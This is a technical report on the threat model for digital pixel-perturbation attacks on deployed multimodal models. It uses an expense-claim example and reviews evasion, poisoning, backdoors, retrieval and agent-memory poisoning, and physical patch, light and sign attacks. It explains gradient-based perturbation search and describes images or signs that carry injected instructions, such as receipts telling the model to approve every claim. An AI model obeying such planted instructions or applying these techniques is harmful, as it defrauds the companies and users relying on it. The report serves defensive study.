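# Digital image perturbations against deployed multimodal models: the inference-time threat model and its scope

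## How a deployed model reads an image, and what a threat model states

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, and sometimes audio or video, along with text. People use such models to transcribe documents, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. As with older image classifiers, an attacker can cause a wrong answer by altering an image's pixels, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. In 2013 the research groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to compute such changes, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, recounts this history.

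How much the weakness matters for a particular product depends on who would exploit it and how. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what they can change, what they know about the system and what access they have to it. The threat model in this report covers digital perturbations, which are changes an attacker makes directly to the pixel values of an image file. The attacker makes them at inference time, when training is over and the model responds to inputs with fixed weights (the numbers that training produced).

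### The running example

For example, a company might use a multimodal model, rented from an outside provider, to process its employees' expense claims. An employee photographs a paper receipt with a phone or uploads an image file. The company's software sends the image to the model with a fixed text prompt that tells it to report the merchant, date and total, and to approve the claim if the total is €100 or less and company policy covers the purchase. If the model approves the claim, the software pays the total the model reports. Otherwise, the claim goes to a clerk. An auditor checks a sample of the approved claims each quarter. For most purposes, the attacker is an employee who has a genuine receipt for €41.80 and wants to be reimbursed €91.80.

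### From file to answer

A JPEG or PNG file stores a picture in compressed form, so the receiving software first decodes it into an array of numbers. Each pixel gets three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 × 1,520 pixels, which gives about 4.9 million numbers. The model uses little else from the file. OpenAI's guide to image inputs states that its models do not process file names or metadata, and Anthropic's *Vision* says the same of the Claude models.

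The image is then resized, in a way that varies by model. Claude models divide it into blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, and each block becomes one visual token, a unit of input processed alongside the word fragments of the prompt. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* uses the A4 page just described as an example. The page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, but older Claude models allow only 1,568, so the service shrinks it to 924 × 1,307 pixels and pads the bottom edge to reach a multiple of 28. Claude 4.7 and later models allow 4,784 tokens and would accept the page at full size. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels. It would also accept the page at full size on the "high" detail setting, but on "low" the service shrinks any image to fit within 512 × 512 pixels. One receipt file therefore becomes several different arrays, depending on the model and setting, and a change that an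 attacker works out for one array may not survive in another.

The software then normalises the array, usually by dividing every value by 255 and then shifting and scaling the result to the range used in training. Decoding, resizing and normalisation are together called preprocessing.

The structure described here can be seen only in models whose makers publish the weights. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one per patch. A projector, a much smaller network, maps each vector into the space the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then takes the projected patches and the words of the question as one sequence and generates the answer. The encoder has about 417 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743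 billion.

Other models have the same three parts but differ in the details. LLaVA-1.5 pads every image to a square, resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels and produces 576 visual tokens (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). Gemma 3 starts with 896 × 896 pixels and 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to get 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Some models cut a large image into tiles, often of 448 × 448 pixels, and encode each tile separately (*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, 2025). Qwen3-VL accepts images near their native size and feeds features from several layers of the encoder into matching layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so the projector is not always the only connection between the encoder and the language model.

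The small vision side of a multimodal model seems to determine much of the information available to the large language side. Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the projector's output to tell an object from its background. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. If other systems behave similarly, a perturbation that misleads the encoder will cause errors in everything downstream, however capable the language model is. However, the experiment involved no attack, and it covered an unusual system whose encoder and language model were never trained together. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) reaches a similar view from the attack literature, arguing that encoders are often pretrained separately on images and have the known weaknesses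 of image classifiers.

Once the company puts the system into service, the weights of all three parts, the preprocessing rules and the prompt stay the same from one claim to the next. The provider may replace the model with a newer version, and the company may reword its prompt. The employee controls the image in a claim, but submitting the claim changes neither the model nor the prompt.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

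Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, regardless of how the input looks or what it started from. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt this definition from Ian Goodfellow and co-authors in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In the narrow sense, which Gilmer and colleagues found in much of the literature at the time, it is a slightly altered version of an input that the model handles correctly. NIST's glossary definition is between the two because it requires a modified input but does not limit the size of the modification.

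Suppose the employee creates an image of overlapping type that no person would take for a receipt, and the model reports a total of €91.80. This image is an adversarial example only in the broad sense. The genuine €41.80 receipt, with each pixel value changed by a few units so that the model reports €91.80, meets both definitions. A forged receipt that shows €91.80 meets neither, because the model reads it correctly, but the fraud still succeeds. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a model error, as in this case, the study of adversarial examples may be missing what matters for that system's security.

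### The formal statement

The rest of the report uses the narrow sense unless it says otherwise, and the narrow sense has a standard mathematical form. Write f for the whole chain from decoded image to text, so that

y = f(x, p)

Here x is the array of pixel values of the image as submitted, p is the text prompt and y is the answer. The attacker submits x + δ in place of x, subject to two conditions:

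‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 255

The perturbation δ (delta) is an array of the same shape as x and holds the amount the attacker adds to or subtracts from each pixel value. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest of those amounts, ignoring sign. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the most that any one value may change. With ε = 8, a value of 200 can become anything from 192 to 208. A value of 250 can go no higher than 255, because the second condition keeps the result a valid image. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 8/255. The budget for each value is small, but the attacker can change 4.9 million values independently on the A4 page.

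The threat model must also state a test of success, S, which maps the model's answer to 1 if the attacker got what they wanted and 0 otherwise. The attack succeeds when S(f(x + δ, p)) = 1. In the narrow sense, S(f(x, p)) must also equal 0, so that mistakes the model already makes on the unperturbed image don't count as successful attacks.

The prompt belongs in the formula because the answer depends on it, at times more than on the image. Lee and colleagues tested their 743-billion-parameter system on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level problems with pictures. It answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with the pictures and 42.3% without them. A perturbation can change an answer only to the extent that the answer draws on the image. A receipt total, for example, comes entirely from the image, since the prompt gives no hint of it. A perturbation that works under one prompt may therefore fail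 under another.

An attacker who can inspect the model, or a similar one, can use gradients to search for a δ that works. Random trial would be hopeless with so many pixel values to set. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer lies from some reference answer. Because the function from normalised pixels to answer probabilities is mostly differentiable, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. Moving every value slightly in the direction that helps the attacker combines millions of small effects, so a change too small to notice at any single point can alter the answer. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, takes many small steps of this kind and pulls δ back inside the budget after each one. The search is approximate and can miss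 a δ that exists, so a failed search does not prove that the image is safe.

### What the attacker may want

The easiest goal is to make the model give any wrong description. In the expense system, describing a taxi receipt as a restaurant bill would be enough. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Dong and co-authors computed perturbations on vision encoders they could inspect, and Google's Bard chatbot then misdescribed the perturbed images. A harder goal is to make the model give a specific wrong description, such as €91.80 instead of €41.80. Zhao and co-authors, also in 2023, achieved both goals against a range of openly available models.

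An attacker may instead want the model to follow an instruction that the user never gave. Bagdasaryan and co-authors blended perturbations into images and audio so that when a user asked about the file, the model gave the attacker's chosen response or obeyed the attacker's instruction. Fu and co-authors used perturbed images to make a model call tools, such as a calendar, that were unrelated to the user's request. The user is the victim in such attacks. In the expense system, for example, a hotel could send its guests digital receipts that carry an instruction to approve every claim, and employees would upload them without knowing about the instruction.

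The two remaining goals, useless output and excessive computation, concern the service more than the answer. If the model returns gibberish or reports every receipt as illegible, claims pile up on the clerk's desk. Vassilev and colleagues list excessive computation as an energy-latency attack, in which an input drives up processing time and energy use. An image that made the model write thousands of words when three lines would do would slow the queue, and the company would pay for the extra words.

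Jain and colleagues tabulate experiments from 65 studies. In 20 of them the attacker tries to cause wrong answers, in 14 to control the model's behaviour, and in 21 to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to produce content that its developer has trained it to refuse. Most of the others concern training data. This distribution does not match the needs of an expense department, since an employee submitting a receipt gains nothing from a jailbreak.

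Attacks with any of these goals can be targeted or untargeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. The untargeted attacker therefore increases the loss on the true answer, and the targeted attacker decreases the loss on the chosen one. If the model misreads the employee's €41.80 as €11.80, this would count as a success in an untargeted study, but the employee would be €30 worse off. Real goals often fall between the two. The employee would profit from any total from €42 to €100, so S should accept any answer in that range.

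Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so at the same budget, untargeted attacks should succeed at least as often as targeted ones. This gives a simple check on published results. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported the reverse, and took this as a sign that the attack's search had got stuck, making the defence look stronger than it was.

### Why "robust" needs a threat model

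Lee and colleagues also tested a model built to the same recipe on degraded images. Moderate noise and moderate shifts in brightness or saturation caused no clear overall loss of accuracy on MMMU-Pro, but very heavy noise lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. It is fair to call the model robust to moderate noise, but the result is no evidence about its robustness to an attacker. Even when both stay within the same ε, random noise changes pixel values in directions unrelated to the model's weights, whereas a gradient search picks directions that cause errors.

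Even a test that includes an attacker can overstate how well a defence works. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Vassilev and colleagues describe a longer history in which researchers test a defence against a weak attacker, publish it, and see a stronger attacker break it. The usual score is also an average, the share of ordinary test images on which the best perturbation found causes an error. It can understate the risk from an employee who chooses which receipt to submit, because the employee can pick one on which a perturbation works.

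A usable claim about the expense system would need to look something like this. The attacker wants the model to report a total that is higher than the printed one but no more than €100 (goal). The attacker can change each pixel value of an uploaded file by up to 8 out of 255 (capability), knows which company supplies the model but not its weights (knowledge), and can file 20 claims a month and see only whether each one is paid (access). Against that attacker, the model reports a false total on fewer than one receipt in a thousand. An engineer can test a claim of this form and may find it false. If any of the four terms changes, for example because the attacker can download the vision encoder, the one-in-a-thousand figure is unsupported until someone repeats the test.

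## Inference time: attacks on inputs, as opposed to training data, weights or code

In an inference-time attack on an expense system, the employee alters only the input x and leaves the function f unchanged. Someone could also turn a €41.80 receipt into a €91.80 payment by tampering with the provider's training images, the finished weights or the training software. That tampering can happen long before anyone files the claim.

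### Stages and capabilities in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by the stage of learning at which the attacker acts. In the training stage, when the developer fits the weights to data, an attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the weights themselves or the code of the learning algorithm. These attacks are called poisoning. In the deployment stage, which corresponds to inference time, an attacker may modify inputs to change the model's answers. NIST calls these attacks, which use adversarial examples, evasion.

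The taxonomy also lists six capabilities an attacker might have. An inference-time perturbation needs only one or two of them.

| Capability | Meaning in the expense system | Does the threat model grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or altering receipts in the provider's training collection | No |
| Model control | Changing the weights | No |
| Source code control | Changing the training program or a library it uses | No |
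| Label limit | Having no say over the totals recorded as correct for training receipts | Not applicable |
| Testing data control | Altering the image in a claim | Yes, within the budget ε |
| Query access | Submitting images and seeing what happens | To varying degrees, sometimes not at all |

Unlike the other entries, "label limit" names a restriction on the attacker, who can place samples in the training data but cannot choose their labels. For example, people may upload malicious files to a security service, where antivirus software labels them. The restriction is irrelevant to an attacker who has no samples in the training data.

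These six come from the part of the taxonomy on predictive AI, meaning systems that output a class or a number. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list four: training data control, model control, query access and resource control, which is the ability to modify documents, web pages or other material that the system takes in while it runs. They do not list evasion among the attacks on generative AI. A multimodal model is generative, but attacking it with perturbed pixels has the form of evasion, so describing the attack in NIST's terms requires both lists. The employee has testing data control, and the hotel that sends its guests perturbed receipts has resource control.

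A "no" in the table means that the attacker cannot change that item, though they may still be able to see it. Vassilev and colleagues note that seeing the data, code or weights can be crucial to a stronger attack. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and describes adversarial attackers as having no access to training data. An attack can take place at inference time without meeting that condition. For example, an employee who had seen every training image but couldn't change any of them would still be limited to inference-time attacks.

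### What the attacker changes, and for how long

An evasion attack changes one image after the model is deployed. The model's weights stay fixed, so the attack's direct effect ends with the answer. Some attackers can reuse a perturbation, since Jain and colleagues describe visual patterns that cause errors across many images and prompts. The attacker still has to add the pattern each time, and images without it are unaffected.

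Data poisoning changes training samples before the model is finished, and the effect lasts as long as the model does. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because some training sets are published as lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace the images there. Jain and colleagues describe Shadowcast, a 2024 attack by Xu and co-authors in which the poisoned image-text pairs look ordinary to a person. A small number of these pairs was enough to make the trained model describe one concept as another. The effect carried over to models with other architectures and survived image compression.

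Shadowcast poisons training data with pixel changes that are as hard to see as those in evasion attacks. To tell the two kinds of attack apart, one must know whether the model received the image during training or at inference, since the size of the change does not distinguish them.

Model poisoning changes the weights directly. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server, one of them can send a malicious update. An attacker can also publish a pre-trained model with hidden behaviour for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that such behaviour can survive fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training.

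Supply-chain compromise is more a route than a separate kind of change, in which a supplier's dataset, software library or model component arrives already tainted. Vision encoders are an obvious target because developers reuse them widely. Jain and colleagues report that Liu and Zhang (2025) planted hidden behaviour in an encoder, and the multimodal models built on it then gave false descriptions without any change to their language models. The harm can also appear after training. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can make the rounded model harmful while the original appears benign. A company that tested only the original would miss the harm.

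### Inference-time attacks that are not perturbations

Many attacks on a deployed model do not alter the input image. In membership inference, for example, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Training lowers the model's loss on the examples it uses, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. A hotel chain could submit its receipts unaltered to check whether the provider had trained on them.

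Model extraction uses queries to learn about the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Carlini and co-authors that recovered the internal width of commercial language models and, up to certain symmetries, one layer of their weights. Extraction often precedes another attack, because an attacker who has learned enough about the weights can compute better perturbations. Both steps take place at inference time, though only the perturbation step alters an image.

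Energy-latency attacks can work with or without image perturbations. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Gao and co-authors in which a perturbed image delays the token that ends the model's answer, making the answer longer. This is a perturbation in the narrow sense, intended to raise the cost of running the model. A short typed instruction to complete some long task before replying could have the same effect without changing any image. The expense department therefore can't use a test that bounds the rate of false totals to assess the risk of long answers or leaked training data, even though all three problems arise after deployment.

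### Four hard cases

An attack can be classified as an inference-time attack if it would work against weights that no attacker had influenced. This test is more reliable than going by when the attacker acted, because some systems keep learning after release and some store the images they receive.

#### A backdoor that an image triggers later

Suppose someone had slipped receipts with a small blue star in one corner into the provider's training collection and labelled each with a total €50 too high. Two years later, the employee adds the same star to a genuine receipt, and the model outputs €91.80. Gu and co-authors demonstrated this kind of attack, called a backdoor, on image classifiers in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to their chosen class. Vassilev and colleagues say that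 backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

This attack is outside the inference-time threat model, although its last step is an altered image, because the star would have no special effect on a model with untampered weights. The image alone may not show whether there was tampering, however, since a model can also accidentally learn to associate a star with a high total from honest data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one makes assumptions about the attack. An investigator would want the training records, or a second model trained without the suspect receipts.

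Some backdoors need no altered image. Jain and colleagues describe one by Yin and co-authors (2025) that activates whenever the model discusses a chosen object or concept. The attack happens only during training, and the user who triggers the backdoor may have no malicious intent.

#### An altered image in a retrieval database

Retrieval-augmented generation pairs a model with a searchable database. For each query, the system looks up relevant entries and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The expense system might retrieve scanned policy pages and sample receipts to check company policy. If r is the set of retrieved entries, the answer becomes f(x, r, p), and an attacker can alter r even when every employee submits a genuine x.

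One poisoned entry in the stored data can change the answers to many questions. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) measured how often a system ranked such an entry first on a question set called MMQA. In one setting, the poisoned entry ranked first for over 90% of questions and the genuine entry for 0.4%, and the model then gave the attacker's answer every time. In another setting, where the attacker had access only to the search component, the figures were 88.8% and 8.8%. *Vis-Poison* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who adds one image per query, controls none of the accompanying text and has no access to the system's internals. The attacker edits an image that is already relevant to the query, so that the search still finds it, and changes the local detail on which the answer depends.

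These are inference-time attacks. Researchers call them poisoning, but the attacker alters the database and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues also classify the poisoning of such databases as indirect prompt injection, and list resource control as the capability the attacker needs. An altered entry keeps working until someone removes it, so persistence is not a reliable sign of a training-time attack.

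These attacks happen at inference time, but not all of them are small perturbations. An edit that changes visible detail may exceed any reasonable ε. One attack compared in *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) is closer to a small perturbation. It uses projected gradient descent to perturb a stored image so that the encoder places it near the image in the user's query. Unlike the employee's receipt, a stored image can mislead someone only if the search selects it. The attack's success rate also needs a stated unit, because one stored image that spoils 500 answers could count as one attempt or as 500 successes.

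#### An image that an agent saves to memory

An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model and acts on its outputs. Some agents also keep a long-term memory of the inputs they have processed. Suppose the company replaces its fixed prompt with an agent that saves each receipt with a caption written by the model, and uses these records when a similar claim arrives. The employee has no access to the memory, but the agent will store whatever the employee submits.

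*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tested pixel-level noise against memories of this kind. The researchers computed the noise on models they could inspect, then used it against other models without access to their internals. In one version, they replaced an image in an existing conversation and left the surrounding text intact, and the attack succeeded in 61.6% of attempts. In the other, the image arrived in a new conversation, and the only text stored with it was a model-generated caption that the noise was designed to steer. That attack succeeded in 58.4% of attempts.

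This case is classified the same way as the retrieval database because the weights never change, but here the system itself writes the harmful entry. In the captioned version, the false content already exists as ordinary text by the time the agent stores the image, so replacing the image with a clean copy would presumably leave the false caption in place. A threat model for such an agent should therefore specify how long after the submission a wrong answer still counts as a successful attack.

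#### A web image that someone later scrapes for training

If a deployed model opens a public web page and misdescribes a perturbed image on it, the attack is evasion. If a developer instead copies the image into a training set and the next model learns something false from it, the attack is data poisoning, which is outside the inference-time threat model. The file may be identical in both cases, so the classification depends on whether the image causes harm at inference or through training.

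An attack on a released system can still be a training attack if the system keeps learning from its inputs. Vassilev and colleagues recount that users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within 24 hours of its release in 2016, and that attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Both attacks relied on this continued learning.

The expense system could acquire the same weakness. If the company fine-tuned its model every quarter on approved claims, a perturbed receipt from January would become a training example in April, labelled with the model's own false total of €91.80. The employee would have gained training data control, and some control over labels, by submitting claims. The image might not do much damage as a training example, since the employee designed it only to fool the current weights. If a clerk had corrected the label to €41.80, the image might even help,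 because adversarial training, a standard defence, trains a model to answer perturbed images correctly.

### Consequences for defence

A provider could verify every image in its training set and still deploy a model that misreads a perturbed receipt, because evasion attacks exploit what a model learns from clean data. Vassilev and colleagues report that training a model on several kinds of input does not seem to make it more robust to perturbations if the training data is all clean. Adversarial training addresses the problem more directly, but they warn that it may become too resource-intensive as the number of combinations of input types grows.

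A filter on incoming images that recognised the blue star would stop that trigger, but it would leave the backdoor in the weights and miss other triggers, as well as backdoors that need no trigger. Removing the backdoor requires changing the model, for example by retraining it or pruning the affected parts. The backdoor may also be hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues note that most existing methods target image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns, and they cite a theoretical construction by Goldwasser and co-authors of backdoors that no inspection could detect. Input checks are not an easy defence against evasion either, since Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to the original problem of classifying them robustly.

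Databases and memories are easier to repair than weights because the company can delete an altered entry, once found, without retraining anything. In an agent's memory, though, deleting the image may leave behind captions and later notes derived from it. To correct past damage, the company would need a log of which answers drew on which entries. If it also fine-tunes on past claims, it should use only those whose totals the auditor has checked against the original receipts.

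## Digital: control of pixel values, as opposed to objects, light or cameras

The model receives an array x whether the employee uploads a receipt as a file or photographs it with a phone, but the employee can control x far more precisely by editing the file. The employee can change a chosen pixel value from 200 to 203, and the software will decode 203. If the employee instead adds a speck of ink to the paper receipt, the resulting pixel values depend on the phone, the lamp and the angle of the shot.

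A digital attack assumes that the attacker sets the numbers in the image and that no camera stands between those numbers and the system. Software may still resize or compress the file, but it does so by fixed rules, whereas two photographs of the same receipt never give quite the same array. In a physical attack, the attacker changes a scene s into s′, for instance with a sticker, a printed sign or a lamp, and a camera produces the array. If t stands for the particular shot, with its distance, angle and lighting, the model's answer is

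y = f(t(s′), p)

instead of f(x + δ, p). The attacker chooses s′ but usually has little say over t, so s′ has to work for most of the shots the camera might take.

### What a camera adds

A sign seen from twice as far away fills about a quarter as many pixels. An oblique angle squeezes the sign in one direction, and lighting scales and tints all its pixel values together. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, and sensor noise adds a small random amount to each. Blur especially damages a perturbation within a small ε, because the perturbation may raise one value and lower the next, and averaging then cancels both changes.

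Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) summarise the early evidence in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Kurakin and co-authors found in 2016 that printed adversarial images still worked when photographed roughly square-on with a phone. Other researchers found that ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working when the viewpoint or lighting varied. Kurakin's favourable conditions are close to those of an employee photographing a receipt on a desk, but not to those of a camera on a moving car.

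To make a perturbation survive the camera, Athalye and colleagues simulate the camera during the search. An ordinary targeted search looks for an x′ close to x that maximises log P(y\* | x′), where y\* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. Their method, expectation over transformation, instead solves

maximise over x′: E[log P(y\* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

t is a random transformation, such as a rotation plus a change in brightness, and E is the average over a chosen distribution T of such transformations. The first term is high when the model gives y\* for most of the transformed images. In the second term, d measures the colour difference between the altered and unaltered images after the same transformation is applied to both, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The search draws new transformations at every gradient step. For a solid object, x′ is the surface texture,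 and t renders the object from a random viewpoint.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV3, an image classifier. On 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen target classes, the classifier gave the target class for 96.4% of simulated transformations. The figure was 83.4% for 200 simulated objects. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with perturbed surfaces and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. It classified the turtle correctly in two photographs and the baseball in ten.

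Robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The simulated objects needed an average colour difference per pixel about a hundred times that of the flat images. The method also does not guarantee success on shots outside T, such as a photograph taken through a rainy windscreen when T contained only clear ones.

### Physical attacks on vision-language models

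In 2026, several research groups applied physical attacks to models that take both images and text. The groups assumed attackers with quite different capabilities, and only some of the experiments used a real camera.

#### Printed patches

*Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals but can send it images and read its text answers. The experiments allowed 10,000 queries. The attack starts from a natural-looking picture, such as one of a dog, and adds noise of at most 16/255 to make the model give a chosen answer. During the search, the researchers simulated changes in lighting, rotations of up to 30 degrees, changes in scale of up to 15%, and bending. They then printed the patches, pasted them into real scenes and captured 100 images with a camera.

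When patches were captured by a camera, four older open models gave the target answer, exactly "I don't know", in 71.5% to 75.7% of cases. When the researchers inserted patches digitally into photographs from a standard collection, the range was 84.7% to 87.5%. Each model's rate was 12 to 14 percentage points lower with the camera, but the scenes also differed, so the camera may not account for the whole gap. The researchers' other physical target, a sentence about wanting to destroy the world, succeeded in about 70% of cases, which rules out the explanation that the models said "I don't know" only because the photographs were poor.

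#### Instructions written on objects

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assume that the attacker knows the target system's name but cannot query it. The attacker writes an instruction addressed to that name, using a separate model to pick wording that stays legible in simulated scenes, then prints it on an object such as a paper bag or poster and leaves it where the camera will pass. The researchers mounted a camera on a small ground vehicle, had six commercial and open models navigate from its images, and counted an attack as successful whenever the model's answer contained the target word.

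Success depended heavily on whether the text was legible. The attack worked in 81% to 99% of trials at one metre, depending on the model, but in only 5% to 36% at five metres. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewpoint. Their results support this up to an angle of 20 degrees, and less strongly at 45, but at 60 degrees it worked in only 3% to 31% of trials. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

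In this attack, the model correctly reads the words printed on a sign but mistakenly treats them as a command. The attack does not perturb pixels in the narrow sense, so a defence that removed small perturbations would leave the sign as legible as before.

#### Projected light

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, shine a coloured triangle onto part of a scene. Nine numbers set the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates, searches for values that cause errors. In a digital version of the attack, they painted the triangle into 300 photographs. The accuracy of four CLIP models, which match images to text labels, fell from 93–98% to 11–36%. LLaVA-1.5 answered 24% of questions correctly, down from 68%.

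For the physical version, the researchers put a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a flashlight and filmed household objects with a phone on a tripod. The models made errors such as calling a backpack a vase, but the order of vulnerability changed. In the digital test, OpenAI's CLIP model had lost the most accuracy and EVA-CLIP the least. Under the real flashlight, Zhao and colleagues list EVA-CLIP among the models fooled more often and OpenAI's among those fooled less often. The change may be chance, because so few objects were tested. Some difference is also expected because a digitally painted triangle can darken a bright surface, while a flashlight can only add light.

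#### Patches on advertising panels

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, a patch of one square metre hangs on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk, and the attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating while a pedestrian crosses. In the other, the attacker uses a two-by-one-metre billboard patch to try to make the model steer right into a concrete barrier. The researchers computed each patch with about 6,000 queries, averaging over small random changes that included shifts of up to five pixels and brightness changes of up to 10%.

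The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The attack succeeded in runs averaging six to eight consecutive frames, spaced half a second apart, so a safeguard that waited for several frames to agree would not have helped. However, the experiment did not test the effects of printing, a lens or weather. Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier evidence that weaknesses found in simulation carry over to physical systems, but they leave trials on a closed course to future work.

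#### Interference with a robot's sensors

*Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, was presented at the same 2026 conference as Liu and colleagues' paper. It describes attacks on models that turn camera images and spoken commands into robot movements. Its threat model explicitly excludes digital attacks and allows the attacker only to direct signals at the sensors. A laser can blind the camera or paint stripes across its image, a projector can overlay a false picture, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt image data as it leaves the sensor. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor used for image stabilisation, causing the stabiliser to blur the picture.

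Lu and colleagues simulated these effects on four models and then attacked a real robot arm, with ten trials per condition. Without an attack, the models completed 5, 8, 10 and 10 of their ten trials. Laser blinding reduced all four to zero, and under projected light no model completed more than one. In simulation, the strongest projected light lowered the success rates of three of the four models by at most about 13 percentage points on any set of tasks. This difference is hard to reconcile with the strong agreement the researchers see between simulation and reality. The real arm performed a different task, and ten trials are few, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain, but a simulated physical attack can evidently be much milder than the real one.

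### What each kind of attacker needs

The five studies share the assumption that the attacker can act near the camera, but they differ on almost everything else.

| Study | What the attacker does in the world | Access to the model or knowledge of it | Real camera in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pastes a printed patch into the scene | Up to 10,000 queries, text answers only | Yes, 100 captured images |
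| Ling and colleagues | Leaves an object with a printed instruction | No queries; knows the system's name | Yes, on a ground vehicle |
| Zhao and colleagues | Shines a coloured shape onto the scene | Probabilities the model gives each label | Yes, phone video |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Puts a patch on an advertising panel | About 6,000 queries per patch | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Aims light, electromagnetic signals or sound at the sensors | No knowledge of the model's internals or sensor types | Yes, ten trials per condition |

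A digital attacker needs none of the entries in the second column. The employee can alter a receipt at home, without going near a company camera or leaving an object for anyone to find. The employee also knows exactly which file the system will receive, and can test that file on a similar model before submitting it.

On the other hand, a digital attacker needs a way to get an image into the system, such as an employee account or a web page that the system visits, whereas a physical attacker can tape a sign to a lamp post without either. Being conspicuous is also often less of a problem for physical attackers, because people take a garish poster for an advertisement, while an auditor might question a garish receipt.

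### Does safety from digital attacks imply safety from physical ones?

A developer who has tested a model thoroughly against digital perturbations might argue that physical attacks need no separate test, since every scene becomes pixels. The argument has three premises:

1. Anything that happens in front of the camera affects the model only through an array of pixel values.
2. A digital attacker could have submitted that same array.
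3. Tests have shown that no array a digital attacker can submit makes the model fail.

The conclusion would follow if all three premises were true. The premise about pixels is true for a model that receives one image at a time, but not for a system with other sensors. When Lu and colleagues used ultrasound to drown out the robot's microphone, two of the four models completed none of their ten trials, although the researchers had not altered the image.

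"Digital attacker" means different things in the other two premises. An attacker who can submit any array can submit a photograph of a defaced road sign. But the attacker in premise 3's tests is almost always limited to images within a small ε of a set of test images, and so couldn't submit that photograph.

Suppose the company has shown that no perturbation with ε = 8 raises the total the model reads from a given scan of the receipt. Someone then puts a black sticker of 128 × 128 pixels on the white A4 page described earlier. The sticker covers only 1% of the pixels, but it changes each covered value from 255 to 0, about 32 times the budget. The company's result therefore does not apply to the altered image. The patches of Liu and colleagues also exceed the budget despite their limit of 16/255, because that limit applies only to the noise added to the picture of a dog, and the dog itself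 replaces whatever was in the scene before.

The argument still fails if the developer raises ε enough to cover stickers. At ε = 255 the attacker may submit any image, including a clean scan of a different receipt for €91.80. A useful model should report €91.80 for that receipt, so it would fail the test. The developer would instead have to define the physical changes directly, for example as arbitrary content in any region of up to 1% of the image, and test against those.

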